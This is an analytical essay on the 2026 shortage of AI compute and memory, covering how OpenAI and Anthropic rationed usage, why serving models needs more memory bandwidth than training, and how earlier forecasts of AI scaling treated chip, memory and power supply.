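The September data give a slightly lower starting point and faster growth. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 0.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and about 2.9 million at the end of 2025, when they held 18 percent of the world's working compute. Their compute grew by a factor of 4.9 during 2025, which raised their share by about 60 percent that year rather than by a third. The 2024 figures are less reliable than the 2025 ones.

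World growth is also slower than in the example. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) found that sales of new compute grow 2.5 times a year. If that rate continues, the total stock grows about 2.6 times a year.

| End of year | Two labs' share if they grow a third faster than the world | Two labs' share if they grow 4 times a year and the world 2.6 times |
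|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 18% |
| 2026 | 24% | 28% |
| 2027 | 33% | 43% |
| 2028 | 43% | 67% |
| 2029 | 58% | All of it |

The middle column looks closer for 2026. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026). A dollar normally buys about 30 percent more compute each year, but chip rents rose by about 30 percent in 2026, which roughly cancels the gain. The two labs' combined compute would then grow about 3.4-fold.

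Anthropic's compute purchases grew fast in 2026 despite severe shortages, with ordinary DRAM prices roughly tripling in the first half of the year. The company spent about $3 billion on compute in the first quarter, about $6 billion in the second and nearly $10 billion in the third. Even if compute prices had risen 30 percent by the third quarter, it would have bought about 2.6 times as much compute as in the first.

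Anthropic got some of its new compute from a competitor, agreeing to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. The deal moved chips from the smallest of the five labs to one with the revenue to pay a high price for them, without adding to the world's supply. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and more than tripled in the next quarter, while OpenAI's tripled in the year to August 2026.

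The other three labs hold about 20 percent of the world's compute, and about 10 percent has gone to China, according to Epoch AI. That leaves at most 70 percent for OpenAI and Anthropic, a limit they would reach in early 2029 on the faster path. The limit is probably lower, since Google and Meta are unlikely to give up the chips they use to select advertisements and recommend posts, because those chips earn much of their income.

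A bad enough shortage would bring that date forward. If expensive memory held the growth of new compute to 1.5 times in 2027, the two labs would need 58 percent of the world's compute by the end of that year to keep quadrupling, compared with 43 percent in the table. They could avoid slowing down in 2027 only by taking this larger share, which would leave them less room to grow in 2028.

### Who gives way?

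Developers can gain compute even as their share of the total falls. On the faster path, everyone outside OpenAI and Anthropic would have about 2.3 times as much compute at the end of 2026 as a year earlier. By 2028 their growth would slow to about 1.5 times a year, and they would face most of the shortage.

Smaller developers and university groups that rent chips by the hour feel higher prices first. When rental prices rise by 30 percent, a fixed research budget buys 23 percent fewer chip-hours. A startup may be able to raise its own prices, but a university lab has no customers to pass the cost on to.

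Rising memory prices increase costs much more for phone and PC makers than for AI chip designers, relative to the price of their products. At the average DRAM price in the third quarter of 2026, the 8 gigabytes in a typical phone cost about $122, up from about $27 a year earlier, though contract prices for phone memory differ somewhat from that average. The extra $95 is almost a third of the price of a $300 phone, which is why phone makers have cut production while AI companies have kept buying.

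Carmakers are probably in less danger than they were in 2021, at least from high prices. Memory is a small part of the cost of a car, so a carmaker can pay several times the old price for memory and still sell the car. But memory makers could stop offering the older products that cars use. Micron's three-year contracts with automotive customers protect some carmakers against this risk.

Chinese buyers go short because the United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and, since December 2024, of HBM as well. The HBM rule also affects Chinese companies that design their own processors, such as Huawei, because their chips need stacked memory as much as Nvidia's do. The United States set these limits deliberately, so any slowdown they cause for Chinese developers is not unplanned. The limits also ease the unplanned shortage for American chip designers, who took over China's share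 of the HBM.

Smugglers get some chips past the export controls, but too few to change the totals much. Epoch AI reports that trade data suggest smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. At $25,000 to $32,000 a chip, that is around 100,000 chips. Even if all were B200s, they would be about 1 percent of the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

### Rationing inside the labs

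The leading labs grew quickly in 2026 but couldn't serve everyone. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described record spending by the big cloud companies as insufficient to meet full demand, because usage was growing faster than the cost of compute was falling.

Anthropic's customers were the first to notice a shortage. Scientific American reports that in late March, heavy users of its Claude models were hitting their five-hour usage limits within 20 minutes. Anthropic told subscribers that they would use up their allowance faster at peak hours. It stopped some outside tools, including the agent program OpenClaw, from using flat-rate subscriptions. A few weeks earlier, the head of its coding product had said that the company had lowered the model's default thinking setting.

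Peak-hour limits save more capacity than their size suggests. Suppose customers need 100 units of compute for eight hours of the day and 40 for the other sixteen. A lab needs 100 units to serve everyone on demand, but only 60 if users spread their requests evenly over the day. The real saving is less than 40 units, because a lab can run research on the idle chips at night.

Compute researcher Lennart Heim told Scientific American that the labs seem to prefer usage limits to higher prices. A person who uses a model ten times as much costs the company about ten times as much, so a flat subscription loses money on the heaviest users. Tighter limits still raise the price of each use, which doubles if $20 buys half as much use as before. The labs can also send easy questions to smaller models, as ChatGPT's automatic mode does.

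List prices show little sign of a shortage. Basic subscriptions have mostly stayed at the same price, though developers also sell more expensive tiers. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses an index of 21,024 posted prices to estimate that the price of AI of a given quality fell by about half each year over 2025 and 2026. But the price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models write many more tokens per task, which could have happened even if chips were plentiful. The index is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Excluding those whose questions may have leaked into training data changes the annual rate by two-thirds.

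OpenAI began to close Sora, its video generator, as its coding assistant, Codex, reached four million developers a week. Scientific American presents the closure as a sign of pressure on compute but doesn't quote OpenAI giving that reason, so Sora may also have closed because too few people paid for it.

How far rationing slows AI progress depends on whether the labs protect research. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving. Moving a quarter of the research and training compute to serving would have raised serving capacity by 38 percent. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic chose to limit customers, which suggests that research came first, although its split may have changed since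 2025. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to follow.

The two uses are also becoming harder to tell apart. Epoch AI found that the value of the coding agents OpenAI's own researchers use has recently been doubling about every month. Those agents run on the same kind of serving capacity as customers' requests, so a shortage of that capacity now affects research directly.

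### Why answering needs more memory bandwidth than training

A language model handles a request in two stages. It reads the whole input at once, then writes the answer one token at a time. In each stage the chips have to do calculations and also fetch data from HBM. They can do both at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the pace:

time = max(calculation time, data-moving time)

Epoch AI applied this rule to Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion weights, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The weights take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack can read 576 terabytes a second, so one pass through the weights takes about 0.87 milliseconds. While the model reads an 8,000-token input, one pass serves all 8,000 tokens. To write a 1,000-token answer, the rack has to make 1,000 passes. For 100 requests at once, the rule gives:

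| Stage | Calculation | Moving data |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 8,000 tokens per request | 100 ms | 1 ms |
| Writing 1,000 tokens per request | 30–50 ms | 918 ms |

While a model is generating text, the parts of the chip that do arithmetic are idle more than 90 percent of the time, so a faster processor with the same memory would barely help.

In training, the text already exists, so the model can process thousands of tokens for each pass through the weights, and arithmetic is usually the limit. This difference between training and generating text is shrinking, because developers now train reasoning models partly by having them write long answers and grading the results. Training also needs plenty of HBM to hold the model and its intermediate results, even when the memory doesn't need to be as fast.

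The gap between the two stages is probably wider in practice than the specifications imply. When Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs, the chips reached about 65 percent of their rated arithmetic speed but only 30 percent of their rated memory bandwidth. Part of that loss is time spent passing data between chips.

Agents further strain memory because their sessions can be long. For each token of a conversation, the model stores data in HBM, called the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to process the text again. With Kimi K2.6, the cache takes about 280 megabytes for an 8,000-token request and about 4.5 gigabytes for 128,000 tokens, which a long coding session easily reaches.

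Long inputs also slow calculation, because the AI model compares each token with all the earlier ones. In Epoch AI's model, which treats every request as new, arithmetic becomes the limit sooner as inputs get longer. But an agent resends mostly the same text at every step. If the operator keeps the cache, the chips can skip most of that work, and the problem becomes storing the cache. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports that long conversations strain HBM capacity and that operators have to move caches to ordinary DRAM and solid-state drives. This saves HBM but adds to demand for two other kinds of memory that were scarce in 2026.

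### Getting more answers from the same memory

Batching, or serving many users together, saves the most. One pass through the weights can produce the next token for every request in the batch. By Epoch AI's formulas, a rack handling 100 requests at once could generate about 109,000 tokens a second in total, and one handling 870 could generate about 667,000. Beyond 870 requests, the rack's arithmetic speed limits its output, so larger batches only make each user wait longer.

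Operators can also overlap the two stages by reading new requests on arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle while the system writes earlier answers. For a batch of 870, the formulas give about 2.2 seconds if the stages run one after the other and 1.3 seconds if they overlap.

Compressing the cache saves scarce memory by using spare arithmetic capacity. The cache normally holds two lists of numbers for each token in each of the model's attention heads, the units that relate one token to another. With 64 heads and 128 numbers per list, that is 16,384 numbers per token in every layer. Kimi K2.6 instead stores a summary of about 512 numbers and calculates attention from it. This makes the attention calculations during writing three to four times as large, but adds little time because the arithmetic units would otherwise be partly idle.

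Developers can reduce the amount of data that has to move by storing numbers at lower precision. Kimi K2.6's weights take half a byte each in Epoch AI's setup. In the older 16-bit format they would take two bytes, and each pass would last 3.5 milliseconds instead of 0.87. Coarser rounding can make a model less accurate, which limits how far developers can lower precision.

In speculative decoding, a small, fast model guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. Each correct guess saves a pass through the large model's weights. Good versions triple the speed of writing output at a given batch size but don't speed up reading input, so the overall gain is 1.6 to 2 times. Epoch AI thinks most major providers already use the method, so much of this gain is already in the 2026 figures and won't relieve the shortage further.

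Chip designers can avoid HBM for part of the work. Reading the prompt needs little memory bandwidth, so a chip built for that stage can use cheaper memory. Nvidia announced one in 2025, the Rubin CPX, with 128 gigabytes of the memory used in graphics cards. Cerebras uses no HBM because it puts extremely fast memory on the processor itself. But each Cerebras chip takes up a whole wafer and holds 44 gigabytes, so Kimi K2.6 would need twelve for its weights alone. This design therefore uses more of TSMC's wafers, which were also scarce by late 2026.

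### Has serving capacity kept up with demand?

Li (2026) reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw compute grew only 2.6 times. A unit of raw compute so became about 1.8 times as useful for agents, as measured by the index of arithmetic, memory and chip links introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026).

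Growth is similar or somewhat slower by other measures. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips has been growing 4.1-fold a year. The 3.4-fold growth in its May model is lower because arithmetic capacity, which grows more slowly than bandwidth, eventually becomes the limit.

Demand appears to be growing faster than any of these, at about 10 times a year. At that rate, even if the world started with 10 times the serving capacity it needed, demand would catch up in two years if capacity grew 3.4 times a year, and in three years if it grew 4.6 times a year.

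However, the tenfold figure comes from counts of tokens that Google and other providers processed, so supply must have grown tenfold too. Providers managed this by using spare capacity, running smaller models and improving their software. The usage limits and high chip rents of 2026 are better evidence that some requests went unserved, which token counts alone can't measure.

Software engineers' token use gives a rough idea of how much demand could grow. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough for about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. Meta's 85,000 employees averaged around 1 million output tokens a day each, if inputs were 25 times as long as outputs. Epoch AI estimates that demand would be 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second if all the engineers who use AI daily used tokens at one of these rates.

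The Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could meet even the top of that range if inputs were 25,000 tokens long, but not if they were 128,000. If capacity falls short, Epoch AI expects the largest models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones, which are improving fast enough to match today's best models soon.

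## What have forecasts of AI scaling assumed about supply?

So far, forecasters have underestimated the growth of AI hardware more often than they have overestimated it. The best-known forecasts listed packaging and high-bandwidth memory as limits early on, but did not include the shortage of ordinary memory or the jump in its price. Most forecasts of a sharp slowdown are for the years after 2027, so nobody can test them yet.

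### Epoch AI's 2024 study of limits in 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* examined whether the compute used in the largest training run could keep growing about fourfold a year. On that trend, the largest run in 2030 would use about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Epoch AI estimated how much power, how many chips and how much data one developer could get by then, and converted each amount into the largest run it would allow. It also estimated a limit from latency, because the steps of a training run must run in sequence and each takes a minimum time.

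| Possible limit | Supply for one developer by 2030 | Largest run, as a multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 500–15,000 |
| Power at several linked sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 1,000–100,000 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 5,000–250,000 |
| Data | 400 trillion–20 quadrillion tokens | 3,000–10 million |
| Latency | – | 150,000–5 million |

Epoch AI based its power estimate on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 16,000 H100s and 27 megawatts to train. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double that gain, and runs to last three times as long. Power would therefore need to grow only about 200-fold (5,000 divided by 24), to 6 gigawatts.

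On the supply side, Epoch AI expected American data centers to have 90 gigawatts by 2030, with 60 going to uses other than AI. The largest developer might have a third of the rest and put 80 percent of its share into one run:

(90 − 60) × 0.33 × 0.8 ≈ 8 gigawatts

Epoch AI expected that power would probably be the first limit on scaling, with 8 gigawatts available and 6 needed, and that chips would be the second. It forecast that chip production would grow by 30 to 100 percent a year, in line with packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Its middle estimate of chip supply allowed a training run 45,000 times the size of GPT-4's.

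Packaging capacity has since grown faster than in the TSMC plans that Epoch AI relied on. TSMC was then planning to expand CoWoS capacity by 60 percent a year through 2026, to about 87,000 wafers a month by the end of that year. The current estimate is 130,000. TSMC now expects growth of more than 80 percent a year from 2022 to 2027, according to index.vn's *TSMC raises global chip market forecast*.

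The power estimate was even further off. Epoch AI projected that AI capacity would grow from 3 gigawatts in North America at the end of 2023 to 30 in the United States by 2030, which implies about 6.5 at the end of 2025. It later estimated that the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 needed about 30 gigawatts at full load. Even if only half of those chips were in the United States, they would need about 15 gigawatts, more than twice the projected amount. Differences in how the two figures count cooling explain only a little of the gap. Epoch AI had deliberately relied on cautious forecasts from utilities and analysts, but developers bypassed the utilities by using their own gas turbines.

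The largest training run has also become a poor measure of AI scaling. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) guessed that by February 2026 no developer had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. They were very unsure, because developers keep their training compute secret. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so if their guess is right, developers used their new chips mostly for other things, such as experiments and serving customers.

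### The International AI Safety Report

In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judge that neither energy nor chip production is likely to stop the largest training runs from growing at current rates until 2030, provided that investment continues. The report came out in February 2026, in a quarter when ordinary DRAM prices nearly doubled.

Bengio and colleagues expect the largest runs in 2030 to need between 4 and 16 gigawatts of power. They think the American build-out can probably support runs of around 10 gigawatts, which is enough for the middle of their range but not the top.

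According to one forecast, chip supply makes training runs 100,000 times the size of GPT-4's possible by 2030, ten times what the trend requires. That figure appears to come from Epoch AI's 2024 study, where it is well above the middle estimate for chips and at the top of the range for power. The two forecasts therefore shouldn't count as independent evidence.

The judgment is also consistent with a serious shortage. One of the reasons Bengio and colleagues give for it is that the big AI companies can take a larger share of the world's chips, which would leave other buyers short. They are less confident about AI progress as a whole. They describe a scenario in which limits on hardware, infrastructure and energy help to slow it, and they list whether chip production, energy and capital can keep up among the main gaps in the evidence.

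### The argument from longer lead times

In 2025 Epoch AI published the opposing case, that compute scaling would slow soon because bigger projects take longer. It argued that investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase in compute at once, because nobody knows how much revenue larger AI systems will bring in. They will pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, wait until the new systems reach customers, and decide on the next increase when they see the revenue. Each round lasts at least as long as the lead time, which is the time from starting a project to releasing the systems it produces. Lead times grow with scale because larger projects depend on slower kinds of construction.

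| Main constraint | One lab's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million–$1 billion | 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

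Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and this was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch AI concluded that longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

A five-year delay may seem too long, because going from $15 billion to a trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases. The delay accumulates because every later round of investment is slower too. A simple formula comes close to Epoch AI's dates. Suppose that a 2.2-fold increase takes one year at first and that each later one takes longer by however much lead times have grown. Then

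years needed = (x + cx²/2) / log₁₀ 2.2

where x is the number of tenfold increases (here 1.82) and c is the number of years that each one adds to lead times.

| Added lead time per tenfold increase | Trillion-dollar stock, counting from mid-2025 |
|---|---|
| None | Late 2030 |
| 4 months | Mid-2032 |
| 8 months | Early 2034 |
| 1 year | Late 2035 |

The result depends heavily on the size of the increase, which is hard to measure. Epoch AI acknowledges that the increase might be 4 months instead of 8, and uses a figure of one year elsewhere in the same article.

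It grants other objections. Investors might not have to wait for deployment if benchmarks became good enough to predict earnings. Companies can sometimes build much faster than usual, as xAI did with Colossus, and they can apply for permits before they have funding. A government could spend heavily to speed things up, and robots might eventually do some of the construction. Developers could also keep training runs growing fivefold a year for another year or two by giving them a larger share of existing compute.

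The predicted slowdown has not happened at the leading labs. In 2026, OpenAI's spending on compute was growing about threefold a year and Anthropic's about fourfold, both faster than the 2.2-fold that Epoch AI had started from. The predicted lead times look about right, since new memory fabs do take two to three years to open. The argument's weak step was assuming that investors would have to wait. Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, so lenders could see returns within months, and the labs rented capacity that cloud companies had started building long before. If revenue stopped growing, investors would have a reason to wait, and the argument would be much stronger.

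*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) extends the argument to what AI can do by modeling the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete. In the model, this length depends on compute and algorithms, and researchers need compute for the experiments that improve algorithms. Slower growth in compute therefore slows progress both directly and by delaying better algorithms.

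### The 15-gigawatt claim

In January 2026 the blogger Martin Alderson wrote that memory would put a "really hard constraint" on AI construction. He relied on a note from the financial firm Macquarie, which estimated that the current supply of DRAM would support only 15 gigawatts of AI infrastructure. He divided those 15 gigawatts equally between 2026 and 2027. In a second post two months later, he called this limit a hard cap until 2027.

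Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts the world's AI data center capacity at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026, which agrees with Epoch AI's figure for chips sold. The claim was therefore already wrong if it meant total capacity.

Alderson's limit of 7.5 gigawatts of new capacity a year was also far too low. If the power that AI chips need grew 1.8-fold in 2026, the world added about 24 gigawatts. Amazon's installation rate in the autumn works out to about 1.4 gigawatts a quarter. The 800,000 TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter need about 2 gigawatts, including the rest of the data center, if each chip is rated at 1,000 watts. Together, that is over 40 percent of Alderson's yearly limit in a single quarter, without counting the Nvidia chips that other companies bought.

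A rough calculation suggests that total DRAM output could never have been the limit. One gigawatt runs about 410,000 chips, each assumed to have 288 gigabytes of HBM and 750 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, which is half of what comes with one CPU in Nvidia's newest racks. If a gigabyte of HBM uses as much silicon as 2.5 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, a gigawatt needs the equivalent of 0.6 billion gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, and 15 gigawatts need 9 billion. Revenue and average prices in the third quarter of 2026 imply that the world makes about 50 billion gigabytes a year, so 15 gigawatts would use less than a fifth of one year's output. Macquarie may have counted only the memory that other buyers had not already claimed, but AI companies outbid many of those buyers.

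Alderson named two developments that could prove him wrong, a switch to chips that don't need HBM and very large gains in efficiency, but neither caused his forecast to fail. He predicted the shortage's effects on users much more accurately. In January he expected tighter free plans and cheaper off-peak use, and by late March Anthropic was limiting its customers more strictly at peak hours. Demand grew so fast that the labs were still short of capacity, even with two or three times the construction he had thought possible.

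### Supply in AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and surpasses the best humans at every cognitive task by about the end of that year. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates how much hardware would be available in the scenario.

Dean expected packaging and HBM to limit chip production. Makers could double the capacity of both each year, but packages and memory stacks were also becoming harder to make, so Dean divided the twofold growth by 1.2 and estimated that chip production would grow roughly 1.65-fold a year. Dean also expected chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year, so total compute would grow about 2.25-fold a year. Leading-edge wafers would become a limit only after 2027, slowing the growth of chip production to about 1.25-fold a year.

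| End of year | Compute in AI 2027 (million H100-equivalents) | Epoch AI's data | Power in AI 2027 | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 | About 20 | 15 GW | About 30 GW |
| 2026 | 40 | 52, if the stock grows 2.6-fold | 29 GW | 54 GW, if power grows 1.8-fold |
| 2027 | 100 | – | 62 GW | – |

The compute forecast has been fairly accurate and, if anything, slightly low. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who worked on AI 2027, also graded compute growth as mostly on pace. However, they estimated that progress across all their measures was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario, a figure they later raised to 75 percent.

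Even a severe memory shortage in 2027 might not bring compute below the scenario's path. If the world adds 32 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and expensive memory limits additions in 2027 to 1.5 times as many, or 48 million, the total including earlier compute would be 100 million, the total Dean assumed.

The scenario's larger error is in its power estimate. Dean assumed about 750 watts per H100-equivalent in 2025, including everything else in the data center, while Epoch AI's figures imply about twice that. If efficiency improves by 40 percent a year, developers will need around 77 gigawatts to run 100 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, about a quarter more than the scenario's 62.

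Lifland said in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that AI 2027's original model of the months after AI automates coding left out any increase in compute. All progress in that period came from better software on the same chips, so growth in chip supply did not affect that part of the forecast. A newer version allows for more compute and gives it a larger role. Lifland recalled that in this version even unlimited coding labor speeds up software research only about 15-fold, because researchers run out of compute for experiments and good ideas about which ones to run.

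### Shorter timelines during a shortage

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo still expected slower growth in training compute and research staff to delay AI. At the pace they had measured, the scenario's jump from automated coding to superintelligence would have happened between late 2027 and mid-2029. After adjusting for the slower growth, they estimated that it would happen between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

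The AI Futures Project then reversed the direction of its forecasts while memory prices rose sharply. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 because of new evidence about AI capabilities.

The largest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an independent AI evaluator, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research.

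The summary of the November update doesn't mention the supply of chips, memory or power. The forecast extrapolates how good AI is at choosing experiments, how much AI speeds up Anthropic's staff and how many research tasks AI performs. It is conditional on no large deliberate slowdown, but the summary doesn't include a similar condition for an unplanned one.

There is a case for leaving supply out of a forecast about the next year or so. Companies have already ordered many of the chips they will use in 2027, and any factory they start now would open too late to add more. The extrapolations also partly reflect past shortages, since Anthropic sped up in 2026 despite the lack of memory.

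But the acceleration may have depended on more chips. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that growth in the compute available for experiments is a likely cause. Anthropic bought roughly 2.6 times as much compute in the third quarter of 2026 as in the first. If Tadepalli is right, some of the speed-up would fade once Anthropic could no longer expand so quickly, and forecasts that extrapolate it would predict dates that are too early.

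### Slowdowns expected after 2027

Forecasters who expect a marked slowdown mostly place it around 2028 or later, but they disagree about the cause. *Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029 because developers will reach the limits of their funding. *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* puts the big slowdown after 2032 and attributes it to a lack of EUV machines and skilled workers.

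Europe 2031 also expects EUV machines to be the main obstacle. In its forecast, compute growth falls from 3.4-fold a year in the past to about 2.2-fold now and 1.25-fold by 2031. Capacity would reach 370 gigawatts in 2031, compared with the 435 gigawatts the AI Futures Project had expected for 2030. The first part of this decline is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 3.4-fold rate probably includes the one-time surge of 2023. The later part is better supported, because memory makers and TSMC compete for the same EUV machines.

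### Too much slowing or too little?

The forecasts that proved too low mostly treated existing plans or allocations as limits. Epoch AI used TSMC's expansion plans and utilities' growth forecasts, and Macquarie's estimate started from the current supply of memory. TSMC raised its plans, developers built their own power plants, and AI companies took memory from makers of phones and PCs. HBM output is less likely to exceed its makers' plans, because memory fabs take much longer to open than packaging lines.

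The forecasts were also too optimistic about some supplies. Epoch AI and Dean both expected leading-edge wafers to be plentiful for the next few years, but 3-nanometer wafers were in short supply by September 2026. Both also focused on HBM and did not foresee that AI servers would compete for ordinary DRAM. Dean expected the cost of an H100-equivalent to fall from $25,000 in 2025 to $15,000 in 2027. Instead, chip rents rose by about 30 percent in 2026, so a budget that was large enough under Dean's assumptions may now be too small. These mistakes have made the forecasts only slightly less accurate so far, because AI companies spent enough to make up for the higher prices. They will matter more in 2027 if memory takes a larger share of budgets that are growing more slowly.

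## How much delay should forecasters expect from a shortage?

A chip shortage that lasts a year delays AI by months, because compute keeps growing during the shortage, but more slowly. If memory is the only problem, the delay in 2027 will probably be one or two months, and the leading labs may avoid even that. A series of shortages lasting until 2030 could delay AI by six months to a year. The length of the delay depends heavily on whether a lack of chips also slows the research that improves AI algorithms, which researchers dispute. A disruption in Taiwan could cause a far longer delay, but it is a separate and less likely risk.

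### From growth rates to months

Suppose a forecaster expects compute to grow by a factor of g each year, but a shortage holds growth to h for T years. Compute has then grown by a factor of hᵀ. On the expected path it would have reached that level after T × ln h / ln g years, so

delay = T × (1 − ln h / ln g)

One year of 2.5-fold growth instead of 4-fold growth causes a delay of 0.34 years, or about 4 months. The delay stays at 4 months if growth then returns to 4-fold, but it keeps increasing if growth remains at 2.5-fold a year. At that lower rate, a hundredfold increase takes 5.0 years instead of 3.3.

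Supply may also catch up. If compute grew 6.4-fold in the second year, it would be back on the expected path, although anything developers had planned for the months in between would still have come late.

Compute isn't the only source of progress. Better algorithms allow a developer to reach the same level of ability with less of it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list estimates that algorithms become 3, 3.5 or 10 times as efficient each year. If algorithms improve by a factor of a each year whatever happens to the supply of chips, then

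delay = T × (ln g − ln h) / (ln g + ln a)

The delay in the example shrinks from 4 months to a little over 2 if algorithms improve 3-fold a year, and to about a month and a half if they improve 10-fold. The range is wide because the leading labs have published little about their training compute since 2024, so nobody can tell how much progress comes from better algorithms and how much from more chips.

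### What slower compute growth does to AI's abilities

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, links compute to the time horizon, a measure of AI ability. An AI agent's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the agent completes successfully 50% of the time. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, and OpenAI's compute for research and training grew at nearly the same rate.

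In the model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. New ideas become harder to find, so in the long run the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to growth in the compute used for experiments. If compute growth drops from 4-fold to 2-fold a year, which is half the rate in logarithmic terms, the horizon takes twice as long to double. Algorithmic progress doesn't make up for the slower compute growth, so the delay is the full 4 months in the example above.

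Whitfill and his co-authors applied the model to OpenAI's own 2025 projection of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028.

| Tasks an AI agent can complete | Delay |
|---|---|
| One week long, half the time | About 2 years |
| One month long, half the time | About 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
| One month long, 80% of the time | About 7 years |

These delays are long because the slowdown in the projection is permanent. Harder tasks are further off, so more of the progress toward them happens at the slower pace. A memory shortage that ends in 2028 would cause much shorter delays.

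The evidence for the model is thin. Whitfill and colleagues tested it on models of different sizes from two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share the same algorithms. The horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, and a single slope explained about 91 percent of the variation. But there were also possible signs of diminishing returns, and when the researchers allowed for these, the predicted delay for week-long tasks rose from 2 years to 7. Because a small change in the curve changes the forecast this much, the forecast is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

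The main objection is to the assumption that only compute limits research, which Whitfill and colleagues call contestable. It rules out AI systems rapidly improving one another on a fixed number of chips. Also counting human researchers as an input changes the result little, since halving compute growth would still slow the horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. But Whitfill and colleagues assumed that the research staff grows 1.6-fold a year, while the amount of research work that AI agents do is growing much faster.

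In its original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected a milder effect. Limits on compute would slow the trend somewhat, and more work on algorithms would make up part of the loss. Progress since then also fits poorly with strict proportionality. Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have improved two to three times as fast as other models on three measures of capability, though a fourth measure showed no acceleration. Compute growth did not speed up to match, so a new method can raise the pace for a while without extra chips.

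### Does a lack of chips slow research too?

AI research uses chips to train new models, to run experiments and, increasingly, to run the AI agents that write code and carry out the experiments. In 2024 only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute went into final training runs, according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. A shortage that reaches the research budget therefore mostly means fewer or smaller experiments. It also limits how much AI agents can do, because they use research compute too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

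The best evidence on the other side is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent interval: 1.5 to 2.8). They attributed perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI and were confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

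*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If that is right, the memory shortage isn't stopping Anthropic from going faster. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check METR's finding. The size of the speed-up is also uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models.

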